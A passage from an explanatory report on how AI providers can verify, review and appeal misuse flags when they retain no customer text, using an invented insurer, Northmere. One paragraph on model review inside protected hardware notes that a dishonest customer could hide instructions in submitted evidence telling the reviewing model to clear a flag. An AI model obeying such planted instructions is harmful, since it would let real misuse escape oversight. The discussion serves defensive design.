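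A good commitment is both hiding and binding. Hiding means the code reveals nothing about the text, and binding means nobody can feasibly find a second text that produces the same code. Real codes, typically 64 characters, are too long for anyone to find a match by guessing.

As with the evidence file, the random number stops outsiders from checking their guesses, and short texts need it most. *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (US Federal Trade Commission staff, 2024) gives the example of a hashed phone number, which looks meaningless but can still identify its owner. A computer that tests ten million numbers a second can try all ten billion ten-digit numbers in about 17 minutes. If a chemist's question has the form "How toxic is this compound?", the same computer could test a million compounds, each with a thousand phrasings, in less than two minutes. A long random number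 creates far too many possibilities to test.

The software should make the commitment when it processes the request rather than wait for the flag. Flags on patterns may come weeks later, and a customer that controls the storage might have tampered with the records by then. At 32 bytes per code, Northmere's million requests a month would need only 32 megabytes of storage.

The sealed records in Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) may already partly serve this purpose, provided that no software other than Anthropic's can write a valid one. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's mentions commitments.

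### Message franking

Encrypted messaging apps have the same problem. If Alice reports a threat she received, the app's operator can't tell whether she made it up, because it never saw the message. Facebook introduced a solution called message franking in 2016. Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart formalized it in 2017, according to *Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019). The formal version uses encryption in which a short part of the encrypted message is also a commitment to its contents.

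The sender's app encrypts the message and includes the commitment. The operator can't read the message, but it adds a tag, which is a code that only the operator can produce or check. The tag records that this commitment passed through the operator's servers. The recipient's app decrypts the message and obtains the secret number that opens the commitment. To report the message, the recipient sends the operator the text, the number, the commitment and the tag. The operator checks the tag, then uses the number to check that the text matches the commitment.

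*Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) describes two requirements for such a scheme. Users must not be able to report a message that nobody sent (receiver binding) or send one that the recipient can't report (sender binding).

Facebook's scheme for attachments failed the second requirement. Dodis and colleagues showed that a malicious user could send an abusive image that the recipient could not report. According to the survey *SoK* (2022), Facebook's servers treated the abusive image and a harmless one as duplicates, and only the harmless one reached the moderators. Ordinary encryption does not guarantee binding, so a provider shouldn't assume that an encrypted record is also a commitment.

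An AI provider has an easier task than Facebook in one respect. In messaging, the sender's app makes the commitment, and a malicious sender can tamper with the app. In the AI systems, the provider's software, or the cloud company's, reads the text and can make the commitment. A customer that ran that software on its own premises could commit to a false text from the start.

Franking also reduces deniability, which the survey *SoK* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023) defines as the assurance that nobody, including the recipient, can prove who sent a message. This could matter to a business if a released transcript leaked. If only the provider can check the code, the business can still publicly dispute the leaked text. But the business may want a signed copy of each code so that the provider can't later substitute another. Anyone who obtained the signed copy and the random number could then prove that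 the leaked text was real.

### Missing messages and missing context

A matching code proves that the released text is genuine, but not that the customer released everything relevant. If two of the Northmere engineer's 40 requests concerned a supplier's website, as in the earlier example, Northmere could release only the other 38, and all of them would match.

Namavari and Ristenpart address this for messaging. In their example, leaving one message out of a conversation makes an ordinary reply look like it mocks someone's loss. In their scheme, the operator counts the messages each person sends and receives, and includes the counts in its tags. A moderator who receives part of a conversation can then see its true order and how many messages are missing.

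An AI provider could number each exchange in the same way. Northmere's release would then show gaps at, say, numbers 23 and 31, and the provider could ask about them. Northmere would have to explain the gaps, though it might have a good reason for them, such as a policyholder's medical details.

Numbering can't show whether the context is fair. The engineer might have explained the test in another conversation, or planned an attack with a different company's model. The monitoring software might also have selected the 40 most alarming exchanges out of 400. The provider can ask for more context, but that exposes more confidential work, and no amount of context would prove that nothing relevant is missing.

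A commitment also cannot show that a statement in the text is true. If the engineer typed "I have permission to test this site", the code proves only that her account sent those words. The letter of permission needs separate evidence, such as a date that Northmere can confirm from its records.

### Redaction

Deleting even one name changes the code for the whole text, so redaction interferes with the check. The software can avoid this by committing to each part of the text separately. Northmere could then release some parts with their random numbers and leave the others as codes. Each part needs its own random number, because a surname is much easier to guess than a whole prompt.

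Messaging researchers have had to solve a similar problem. According to *SoK* (2022), reporting one abusive message under earlier franking schemes could expose the whole session, but a later design lets the victim choose which messages to reveal.

Redaction sometimes removes the evidence the provider needs. If Northmere removes the address of the website, the provider can't tell whose site the engineer attacked. Northmere could replace the address with the label "our own site", but the provider would have to take Northmere's word for it. The monitoring software could supply a more reliable label by comparing the address with a list of sites Northmere had registered in advance.

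### Other people's data, privileged files and trade secrets

The report *Outside Looking In* (2022) argues that message franking doesn't break the promise of encryption, because someone who took part in the conversation chooses to reveal it. Northmere's case is less simple because the company chooses whether to reveal the requests, but the engineer wrote them and they may be about a policyholder.

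Northmere's consent to a release does not count as the policyholder's consent. The validity of the engineer's consent would also be doubtful, because an employee can't easily refuse her employer. Under European data protection law, Northmere would therefore probably have to rely on another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned.

Replacing names with codes may help. The National Law Review describes a case in which an independent assessor received comments from shareholders and creditors under codes instead of names. An EU court found that such comments may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people. In 2025, the EU's highest court accepted that the answer can depend on the recipient, but it judged the duty to inform people from the perspective of the organisation that collected their data. Northmere might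 therefore have to tell policyholders about possible releases even if the provider could never identify them. Even without a name, a claim that describes a rare injury in a small town can identify someone.

Legal privilege is harder to protect. It generally belongs to the client, so a law firm can't give it up on its own. A confidentiality agreement with the provider may not help, because it doesn't bind whoever is suing the client. American courts have mostly rejected the idea that a client can show privileged material to one outsider and withhold it from everyone else. A law firm should normally refuse to release privileged text, whatever kind of misuse was flagged.

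Trade secret law is more flexible. It generally protects information as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and the owner can usually share it under a written duty of confidentiality without losing that protection. The practical risk is that reviewers can't forget what they have read. In the earlier drug company example, a provider that also sells drug discovery tools would learn the structures of 30 candidate compounds. Replacing the compounds with codes would protect them, but the reviewer could no longer tell whether they were drug candidates or nerve agents.

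### Review by someone other than the provider's staff

The customer and the provider could instead send the text to an independent reviewer, such as a security company, and agree beforehand to accept its decision. The provider would receive that decision and the general reasons for it. This would suit Northmere, because many companies can judge a security test. It would be harder for the drug company, because the people best able to judge its compounds may work for competitors. An independent reviewer also still counts as an outsider under the rules of privilege. A lawyer hired by the customer may be able to read the text without endangering privilege, but the provider has less reason to trust the result because the lawyer works for the customer.

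The provider's reviewer could instead work inside the customer's environment. The reviewer would pass the customer's background checks, read the text on the customer's computer and take away only the answer. This prevents copying and makes deletion simple, but the reviewer still remembers the text. The customer also decides what appears on the screen, so the provider needs commitments here too. The process is slow, and a provider with thousands of customers can't keep a cleared reviewer ready for each, so it would probably suit only large banks and similar customers.

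A model could also review the flagged text inside protected hardware. The processor keeps the text encrypted in memory, so even the machine's operator should be unable to read it. Before sending anything, the customer uses remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the exact program it is running. The program reads the text, returns a verdict and erases the text.

This differs from the second classifier in the earlier calculations because the customer can add evidence. Northmere's second check left 90 flags on authorised tests, 8 on misread text and 16 on real misuse, a precision of about 14%. Suppose a model that could also read the letters of permission cleared 80 of the 90 authorised tests and wrongly cleared 2 of the 16 cases of real misuse. Precision would rise to about 44% without anyone at the provider reading the flagged content or the letters.

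Those figures are assumptions, and there is little public evidence. In the talk abstract *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that protected hardware and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges, and gives no results.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that it judges well. The model may repeat the original classifier's mistake, and a forged letter might fool it more easily than a person who could phone the signatory. A dishonest customer could also hide instructions in the evidence telling the model to clear the flag. The customer has to check the program again after each software update.

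Even a verdict can leak information if the provider is allowed to ask enough questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, which is enough to pick out one compound from a large catalogue. The two sides should fix the questions in advance and limit the model to one run per flag.

### When refusal could mean suspension

A customer that refuses a request under Customer Lockbox may be left with the fault the engineer wanted to repair. Google's service guarantees don't cover disruption to the extent that a customer's use of Access Approval causes it. These consequences follow directly from the refusal. An AI provider could add a much more serious one by suspending the account, and a company that depends on the model may not be able to consent freely under that threat.

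One test is what the provider would have done if it had never requested the text. At a 33% chance of misuse, it already had grounds to suspend Northmere, so the request gives Northmere a way to avoid suspension. The choice is unpleasant, but Northmere is better off for having it. At 4.7%, the provider would have left the account alone, so suspending Northmere for refusing would punish it for protecting its data, and any consent it gave would be under threat.

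The provider knows its own threshold and the customer doesn't, so under this test the provider could always claim that it was about to suspend the account. To address this weakness, it could record its intended response before it sends the request and let an auditor check the record later.

The test also does little for a law firm that isn't allowed to release the text. The firm has little real choice if it must either break a professional duty or lose the service, even if the provider had good grounds for suspension. The provider should offer these customers a form of review that they can lawfully accept.

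A refusal is still evidence of misuse, but its strength depends on how often honest customers refuse. The table starts from the 4.7% chance of misuse that remained after Northmere cleared the weaker flag, and it uses invented refusal rates.

| What the text contains | Honest customers who refuse | Misusers who refuse | Chance of misuse after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing confidential | 10% | 80% | 28% |
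| Policyholders' data | 40% | 80% | 9% |
| Privileged legal files | 90% | 95% | 5% |

Only the first refusal raises the chance above the 20% threshold. The provider learns almost nothing from a law firm's refusal, because nearly every law firm would refuse.

Refusing to release the flagged text doesn't prove misuse, because release can harm honest customers too, especially those with the most confidential work. A provider that treated every refusal as guilt would mainly punish hospitals, law firms and drug companies. If release were harmless and the provider could verify the text, refusal would reveal misuse through what economists call unravelling: each innocent customer would release the text to set itself apart from the misusers, until only misusers refused.

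More private forms of review would make a refusal more informative. Suppose Northmere could choose the protected hardware, and only 5% of honest customers in its position refused every option, while 80% of misusers still did. A refusal would then raise the estimated chance of misuse from 4.7% to about 44%. But some misusers would accept review by a model because they expected to fool it, so the provider would have to examine an acceptance as carefully as a refusal.

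## Appealing a decision based on content the provider never saw

Suppose the provider suspends Northmere, the invented insurer, over its engineer's 40 requests, although Northmere's compliance officer has reported that the requests were authorised. Northmere appeals. The provider's appeal reviewer starts with the same information the first decision-maker had: the company's name, the category "offensive cyber" and the severity "high".

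Northmere could argue that the flag was wrong because the engineer had permission. It could also argue that suspending the whole company was too harsh a response to one flag about one person. The provider can judge the second argument from its own records, which show how many flags the account had, whether the provider knew which user was responsible, and whether it waited for a reply. An appeal can therefore correct some bad decisions even if nobody at the provider reads the text.

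### What an appeal needs

| What an appeal needs | If the provider can read the text | If it has only a category and a severity |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the flagged activity | It can quote the requests | It can give a case number and a time, and the customer has to find the requests |
| Reasons | It can explain how the requests broke a rule | It can explain only why it acted on the flag |
| Time to answer | The customer needs time to explain | The customer also needs time to search its logs and investigate |
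| A reviewer who did not make the decision | This person can reread the text and disagree | This person sees the same two labels |
| A rule for the account in the meantime | The provider can judge the danger of leaving it open | The provider has to guess from the severity |
| A burden and standard of proof | The provider holds the main evidence | The customer holds nearly all the evidence |

A notice that contained only the two labels would leave Northmere's staff searching a month of traffic. A useful notice would add the case number, the start and end times, the user or access key, the rule in question, and the provider's action and its duration. None of these details would reveal the flagged text. Anthropic could name the Safety Case it acted on when it restricts an account, and OpenAI could name the alert.

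The provider can't explain what was wrong with requests it hasn't read, but it can list what it relied on. If it relied on "one high-severity flag, two earlier flags and no reply within seven days", Northmere can contest each item, for example by showing that it replied on the fifth day. The monitoring software could also write an explanation of the flag and send it only to Northmere, to help it find the problem. However, a language model's explanation of a score may not describe what produced the score, so it shouldn't count as proof of misuse.

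A new reviewer adds little without new evidence, so they need the authority to accept documents, question the customer's investigators and request a one-off release of the flagged content. It would also help if the reviewer worked outside the team that suspends accounts.

If the whole account stays suspended during a long appeal, most of the harm happens before anyone decides. The provider could instead use a reversible measure, such as pausing only the engineer's access, and set a date when the pause ends unless the reviewer extends it. That date would give the provider a reason to decide quickly.

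### Google's ban and Microsoft's review

Seeing the content doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that Google had closed the account of a father in San Francisco over photos of his young son's swollen genitals. A nurse had asked for the photos before a video consultation in February 2021, and the father's phone copied them to Google's servers. Google's software flagged them as child abuse images, and Google reported him.

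Google's staff could see the photos, and the father explained them in an appeal, but Google rejected it. The police investigated and concluded that no crime had occurred. The father sent Google their report, but it still refused to restore the account. Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos. It had also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which it considered a further problem.

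The medical consultation best explained the photos, but Google's reviewers could not see it in the images. An AI provider's reviewer would have the same difficulty with a security test or a chemist's toxicity query. The father's second appeal did include strong outside evidence but also failed, so an appeals process also needs a rule about how much weight to give such evidence.

A provider can sometimes reach a conclusion without seeing customer content, as Microsoft did in 2025. That August, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft opened a review, and in September its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had not accessed the customer's content and had relied on its own business records, including financial statements,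 internal documents and messages.

Those records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including details of the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions and services but did not cut off the whole ministry. An earlier Microsoft review, in May, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access, partly because of its privacy commitments to customers.

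This is encouraging for large, long-running activity that leaves traces in bills and emails, especially if an outsider supplies specific allegations to check. A burst of 40 text requests leaves almost none. For Northmere, the provider's records might show whose key sent the requests and when, but not whose website they targeted.

### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is too weak to settle the matter, while the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence has to be. Civil courts in many countries require a claim to be more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for some serious decisions. That standard has no official number, but suppose it means 75%.

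At a 75% standard of proof, the provider has to show that the chance of misuse is above 75% if it bears the burden. If Northmere bears the burden, it has to show that the chance is below 25%. Anywhere in between, the side with the burden loses. In the earlier example, a flag that survived a second automated check had a 62% chance of being right, which fell to 33% after Northmere's own review cleared it. Both figures are between 25% and 75%, so the burden alone would decide the appeal. At a 50% standard, the burden matters much less, and if the chance of misuse were 33%, Northmere would win whichever side bore the burden.

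The cost rule used earlier can help set the standard. With Northmere's costs of 50 for a wrongful suspension and 200 for missed misuse, a suspension is worthwhile when the chance of misuse is above 20%. Permanent closure does more harm to an innocent customer. If a wrongful closure cost 200, the threshold would be 200/(200 + 200), or 50%; at a cost of 600, it would be 75%. A 33% chance of misuse could therefore justify a temporary suspension but be far too low to justify closing the account.

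Even 62% may be weaker evidence than it looks, because it is an average over similar flags and includes nothing specific to Northmere. Legal scholars discuss a similar problem using a hypothetical case in which a bus hits someone at night and one company runs 80% of the buses in town. Many people think it would be wrong to hold that company liable on the percentage alone, even though it is probably responsible. A provider that suspends a customer because most flags of this kind are correct is relying on the same kind of evidence. That seems acceptable for a short suspension while someone investigates, but much less so for a permanent penalty.

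Ordinarily, whoever imposes a penalty should prove the case for it, and whoever has the evidence should produce it. In a dispute over a deleted social media post, both principles put the burden on the platform. Under zero data retention (ZDR), they conflict because the provider imposes the penalty but can't see the text, and the customer has the evidence.

Courts often split the burden of proof in such cases, and an appeal could do the same. The provider would first identify the flag and list the facts it relied on. Northmere would then have to produce specific evidence, such as the dated letter of permission, sign-in records and a signed conclusion from someone outside the engineer's team. If it did, the provider would have to show that misuse was still likely enough to meet the standard. If Northmere produced nothing and gave no good reason, the provider could rely on the flag.

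### The appeals that providers offer

OpenAI has the clearest published route for appeals. In May 2026, it asked people who disagreed with its decisions to email its trust and safety team or contact support (*Transparency & content moderation*). By 29 July, it had replaced this with an appeals form, according to the later version on its Italian website (*Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*). Customers in the UK, Australia and Brazil can also file separate appeals under local rules.

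In the policy, OpenAI commits only to reversing its action if an appeal succeeds. It says it "may" notify the customer of its decision, with details and reasons, and "may" reassess the decision in light of new information. The policy sets no deadline for a reply and no standard of proof. It also doesn't guarantee a different reviewer or specify whether a restriction stays in place during the appeal. Because this is a general policy for OpenAI's services, a large business might negotiate better terms in its contract.

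OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process. The May version gave "manifestly unfounded notices" as an example, but the July version omits it. A customer that can't release its text might reasonably worry that OpenAI would treat an appeal with little evidence as misuse. OpenAI could remove this worry by promising not to penalise appeals made in good faith.

For Private Safety Processing, OpenAI invites customers to share information if they want to appeal. Its August announcement doesn't specify whether OpenAI will hear an appeal from a customer that shares only its own conclusion about the flag, how OpenAI would verify shared text, or what OpenAI does with its record of the flag if the customer proves the flag wrong. The technical white paper may supply some of these details.

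Anthropic leaves the first review to the customer, but its September announcement doesn't describe a way to appeal what Anthropic does afterwards. If Anthropic suspended Northmere even after it reported "authorised use", Northmere would have had its chance to explain in its own review, but it would still need someone to review Anthropic's decision.

AWS may ask an Amazon Bedrock customer about its use before suspending access, which likewise lets the customer explain itself first. A customer that reaches a model through a cloud company also needs to know which company made the decision it is appealing. If the cloud company runs the safeguards and suspends the account, the model's developer may have no record of the flag and no power to restore access. The contract should name the company that hears the appeal.

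### Flags that outlast their evidence

An appeal may come long after the flagged text is gone, because a classifier's result can be kept much longer than the 30 days that Anthropic's customers must store the text. Anthropic kept "trust and safety classification scores for 7 years" for all its products, according to its *Data input controls and audit*, an older statement apparently from 2024. At that time, it deleted business customers' prompts within 30 days, or kept them for 90 days if they might have broken its rules.

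Anthropic's newer documents, including its guidance for ZDR customers and its developer documentation, give no retention period for scores. Seven years therefore appears to be the latest figure it has published, and it may still apply.

This matters most when a provider adds up flags. Suppose an engineer at the invented company Northmere triggers a flag in March, nobody reviews it, and the text expires in April. A different flag arrives in September. In the earlier calculation for sessions, one flag raised the chance of misuse to 3.5% and two independent flags raised it to about 98%. If the March flag was an authorised test, the provider should ignore it and estimate 3.5%. But Northmere can no longer show what happened in March, so the provider might estimate 98% and suspend the company.

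Providers have reason to keep scores for years because a patient attacker could spread attempts over many months. Scores also take up little space and reveal much less than the text does. But a provider can keep them and still give less weight to an unexamined flag once the customer can no longer contest it.

Northmere's contract could prevent most of this. It could require the provider to send notice within a few days of each flag, and the customer to preserve the flagged records until the case and any appeal had ended. The provider could store each flag's disposition with its score, so that a cleared flag could still be identified as cleared two years later. After the text expired, an unreviewed flag could remain in statistics about the classifier but stop counting towards a suspension. The flag could reasonably still count if the customer had received notice and deleted the text anyway.

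### Whether the Digital Services Act applies

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of some online services a legal right to reasons and an appeal. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. When a hosting service removes content or suspends an account on the grounds that the user's content broke the law or the service's terms, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the rule the content is said to have broken and how the user can challenge the decision.

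Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so a platform can't leave complaints entirely to software. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Eder, Russo and colleagues explain in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the body's decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform must engage with the process in good faith. Eder and Russo work for one such body, User Rights in Berlin.

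Articles 20 and 21 probably don't cover a business's private use of an AI model. They apply to online platforms, which store users' information and spread it to the public, whereas Northmere's requests to a model are not public. OpenAI runs some public features, including a store where customers can publish customised versions of ChatGPT. If Northmere published one and OpenAI removed it, the two articles might apply to that removal but not to a suspension of Northmere's programming account.

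Whether Article 17 applies is harder to decide, because a hosting service doesn't have to publish anything and the users the article protects can be companies. An AI provider that stores a customer's uploaded files may well be a host for those files. A provider that answers a request and keeps nothing is much harder to describe as one. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) may therefore have the weakest legal claim to an explanation, even though they need one most because nobody at the provider can read the text.

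Even if Article 17 applied, it might not help much. It requires reasons as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances, and a provider that had only a category and a severity could argue that it had nothing more precise to give. For now, a business customer should assume that its appeal rights come from its contract.

### How Appeals Centre Europe decides without content

The Act has nevertheless produced the best evidence on appeals where the decision-maker can't see the content. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, hears disputes about social media platforms. It asks the platform for the content and, if the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, may decide in the user's favour without judging whether the user broke the rules. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) calls this a "default decision".

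Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* breaks down the more than 16,800 decisions the Centre issued in that period.

| Type of decision | Number |
|---|---|
| The Centre reviewed the content | Nearly 5,000 |
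| The platform sent no content, so the user won by default | 10,000 |
| The dispute fell outside the law's scope, so the platform won | 1,950 |

About 60% of decisions were therefore default decisions in the user's favour. In the Centre's previous report, which covers an overlapping period, the share was 72%. The latest figures include 1,950 decisions on disputes outside the law's scope, which the previous report's chart does not list separately. Without them, the latest share would be about 67%, so some of the fall may come from a change in what the Centre counts.

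When the Centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 74% of the time. Many of these disputes concern posts that a platform left online after someone reported them, which the Centre can often open through a link, so the figure doesn't measure how often platforms wrongly punish users. The Journal reports that in about 1,000 such cases about fraud and scams, the Centre found that 86% of the posts broke the rules.

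Account suspensions are a closer comparison for Northmere. By March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe had reviewed the content behind fewer than 150 suspensions and overturned only 35% of them. If the suspensions it couldn't review were similar, about two-thirds of the users who won by default had broken the rules. Platforms may have sent content mainly when their case was strong, so the true share could be lower. Either way, winning by default is poor evidence that a user was innocent. The effect is milder at User Rights, which Eder and colleagues report found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded cases but 72.1% of those that received a substantive legal review.

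A default decision may also achieve little, because platforms don't have to follow it. Appeals Centre Europe hears every week from users frustrated that a platform hasn't acted on a decision in their favor. Eder and colleagues found that TikTok handled content in line with User Rights' recommendations almost 90% of the time, while Meta's platforms did so about 13% of the time.

Platforms sometimes cite privacy when they withhold content, much as AI customers might. In its first reporting period, which ended in August 2025, Appeals Centre Europe could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube. YouTube replied that the Centre lacked the safeguards needed to receive user data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, which may have removed a legal obstacle. Yet between October 2025 and September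 2026, the Centre requested more than 850 pieces of content from Google, which owns YouTube, and received two.

A step that takes less work has worked better on some platforms. Some dispute bodies begin by sending the platform the user's explanation and inviting it to reverse its decision. Eder and colleagues report that this resolved 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights, though the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. An AI provider could similarly reconsider a suspension as soon as it received the customer's disposition, before a formal appeal begins.

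AI providers should not follow these bodies in excluding disputes over hacked accounts. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept such disputes, and Hungary's dispute body has rejected cases in which a platform suspended an account after a hack. An appeals process for AI customers needs to cover stolen credentials explicitly.

### When the evidence never arrives

An appeals process needs a rule for cases in which nobody produces the flagged text. The provider could uphold the flag and keep the restriction, drop the flag and lift the restriction, or choose between these based on severity.

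Appeals Centre Europe's default favours the user because the platform made the decision and also failed to supply the content. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the customer has the text, so a rule that penalised whoever withheld the evidence would favour the provider, even when the customer is a law firm that isn't allowed to release the text.

If flags lapsed whenever the text was missing, a guilty customer could delete the text and keep its account. If they always stood, a provider could send vague notices and win whenever a customer couldn't identify the requests. The better rule depends partly on how easily innocent customers can produce the text. Suppose that every misuser withholds it, that a share h of innocent customers can't release it, and that the reviewer clears all the innocent customers who do. Letting the flag stand then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × h × C_fp, and letting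 it lapse has an expected loss of p × C_fn. The flag should stand when

p > (h × C_fp) / (h × C_fp + C_fn)

The table uses Northmere's costs of 50 and 200 and the invented refusal rates from the discussion of content releases.

| What the text contains | Innocent customers who can't release it | Chance of misuse above which the flag should stand |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing confidential | 10% | 2.4% |
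| Policyholders' data | 40% | 9% |
| Privileged legal files | 90% | 18% |

A raw flag with a 3.5% chance of being right would stand against a customer with nothing confidential to protect, but it would be dropped if the customer were an insurer or a law firm. A flag with a 62% chance of being right would stand in all three cases.

Basing the default on severity would reflect how much worse a missed biological attack is than a missed scam, but it would also let nearly every flag for catastrophic misuse stand, including raw flags that are wrong about 28 times out of 29. With the catastrophic cost of 100,000 used earlier, the threshold falls below 0.05% for all three kinds of customer. The customer can't check how the software assigned the severity, and the provider would win more appeals if its software labelled more flags as severe.

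Whether the flag counts against the customer should depend mostly on why the evidence is missing. The severity of the suspected misuse is a better guide to what the provider should do while it is missing.

| Why the text is missing | Ordinary flag | Flag for a possible catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| It expired before the customer received notice | The flag lapses | The flag lapses, but the provider may add automated checks to new requests |
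| The provider never identified the requests | The flag lapses | A short pause on that kind of request while the provider corrects the notice |
| The customer may not lawfully release it | The customer's own review decides, subject to audit | A limit on that kind of request until a reviewer acceptable to both sides has examined the text |
| The customer deleted it after receiving notice | The flag stands | The flag stands |

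A flag should lapse if the text expired before anyone told the customer about the flag. The provider controls when it sends the notice, so without this rule it could wait 31 days, until the text has expired, and face no challenge. If we weighed only the harm from wrongly keeping a flag against the harm from wrongly dropping it, a flag with a 62% chance of being right should sometimes stand even in these cases.

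Cases remain hard when the text is privileged and might also help someone cause a catastrophe. For instance, a biotechnology company's lawyers might trigger a biology flag by using a model to analyse a dispute over a dangerous pathogen. Blocking further requests about that pathogen would not affect the rest of the firm's work, but it could leave a client without help in the middle of a trial. Requiring a reviewer to be found within a few days would limit the harm.

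The contract should also define what happens when a flag lapses. At a minimum, the provider would restore access and stop counting the flag in later decisions. Otherwise, Northmere could win its appeal in March and have the same flag counted against it in September.

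## Who bears the cost of wrong flags and what they do to customer trust

Suppose Northmere, the invented insurer, wins its appeal and regains access after three days. Winning doesn't compensate it for the three days its claims handlers worked without the model, or for the time its compliance officer spent on the case, which was most of those three days.

| Who bears the cost | What it consists of |
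|---|---|
| The customer | Review hours, storage, work that stops, employees under suspicion |
| The provider | Support staff, computing for extra checks, lost sales, an occasional legal claim |
| End users | A policyholder whose claim stalls, or whose medical details a security reviewer reads while checking a flag |
| Outsiders | Theft, damage or injury when a reviewer clears real misuse |

Work stoppages can quickly become the customer's largest cost. Tom's Hardware reported that Belo, an Argentine start-up, lost access to Claude on more than 60 accounts for about 15 hours after what it called a vague notice of a policy violation. Belo could appeal only through an online form.

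The suspicion that false flags create is harder to price. If Northmere's 500 false flags a month fell evenly and independently on 1,000 employees, all but two or three would get at least one within a year. With the second automated check, which cuts false flags to 10 a month, about 11% would. In practice the flags would cluster on people like the engineer, whose manager might start to doubt her even though every flag was wrong.

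### Northmere's monthly bill

Reviewing Northmere's 518 raw flags at half an hour each takes 259 hours a month, more than one and a half full-time jobs. About 250 of those hours go to false flags. After the second check, 26 flags remain, and reviewing them takes 13 hours, including 5 hours on false flags. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs $80, the monthly bill falls from about $21,000 to about $1,000. The time spent per true flag falls from over 14 hours to less than one, but the second check also discards two true flags.

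Half an hour is enough to resolve a flag on a misread paragraph about a hacked laptop, but not the engineer's case, which requires a phone call, her sign-in records and a comparison of 40 requests with a letter. If three of the 26 flags took a full working day each and the rest took half an hour, the total would be about 36 hours.

### Who pays under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). A customer that stores the records in its own cloud account pays the cloud company to store, read and write them, and to move data out of the cloud (egress). The customer's own staff also do the reviewing.

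Storage would be a small part of Northmere's cost. If each of its million monthly records takes up 20 kilobytes, storing them would cost about 50 cents a month and writing them about $5, at Amazon's 2025 list prices. The cost of reading them depends on how the monitoring software works. Reading all the data once would cost about $2, even if the data left Amazon's network. If the software reread the full 30 days of records every 15 minutes, the cost would reach about $6,000 a month at the same rates. Anthropic is unlikely to have designed it so wastefully, but its customers should ask how often the software rereads the records, since they pay for the reads.

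Anthropic also says that the options in EFS don't change its prices. They can still raise a customer's bill, because customers can't submit new batch jobs under EFS, and these have normally cost half as much as ordinary requests. An insurer that wanted to summarise old claims overnight would have to pay the full rate. According to Anthropic's documentation, a customer that uses its own encryption key with Anthropic's most capable models also loses structured outputs, a feature that forces the model's replies into a fixed data format. A company that relies on it would have to rewrite some of its software.

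In return, the customer avoids the work of approving a new company to hold its data. Businesses told Anthropic that this involves notifying all their own customers and updating contracts, which could easily cost a bank more than the storage does.

OpenAI likewise requires customers who combine zero data retention (ZDR) with Private Safety Processing to set up storage that they control, so they presumably pay for it. It also makes ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero retention has only moved the burden of investigating incidents. He is right about the labour, though some of it was always work that only the customer could do.

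Storing the records also creates a legal risk that the original form of ZDR avoided. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the newer designs do keep a record on the customer's servers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain it.

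### What contracts provide after a mistaken suspension

Under standard contracts, the customer bears nearly all of the loss. The table describes the ordinary business terms of three companies in 2025, except for OpenAI's notice period, which comes from its newer procedure for GPT-5. The companies may have changed their terms since, and a large bank may have negotiated better ones.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
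|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | A reasonable belief that the customer or a user is breaking the rules, or a risk to the service | Broken rules or a security risk | Broken terms or a security risk |
| Notice | Reasonable efforts to give written notice | Usually seven days after a warning about repeated high-risk requests | Suspension can begin as soon as AWS gives notice |
| Service credits | Only under a separate agreement | Only under a separate agreement | None for the period of suspension |
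| Limit on liability | Fees for the past 12 months | Fees for the past 12 months | Fees for the past 12 months for the service concerned |

The exclusions matter more than the limit on liability. All three companies excluded lost profits, and Anthropic's terms ruled out any liability for the consequences of a suspension. Suppose Northmere spends $30,000 a month on a model through Amazon Bedrock and a mistaken three-day suspension loses it $200,000 of business. Northmere would bear the whole loss and get no credit. If a technical failure at Amazon had caused the same interruption, Amazon's published scale would have given Northmere a credit for the entire month's bill, although Northmere has no more control over the classifier than over Amazon's servers.

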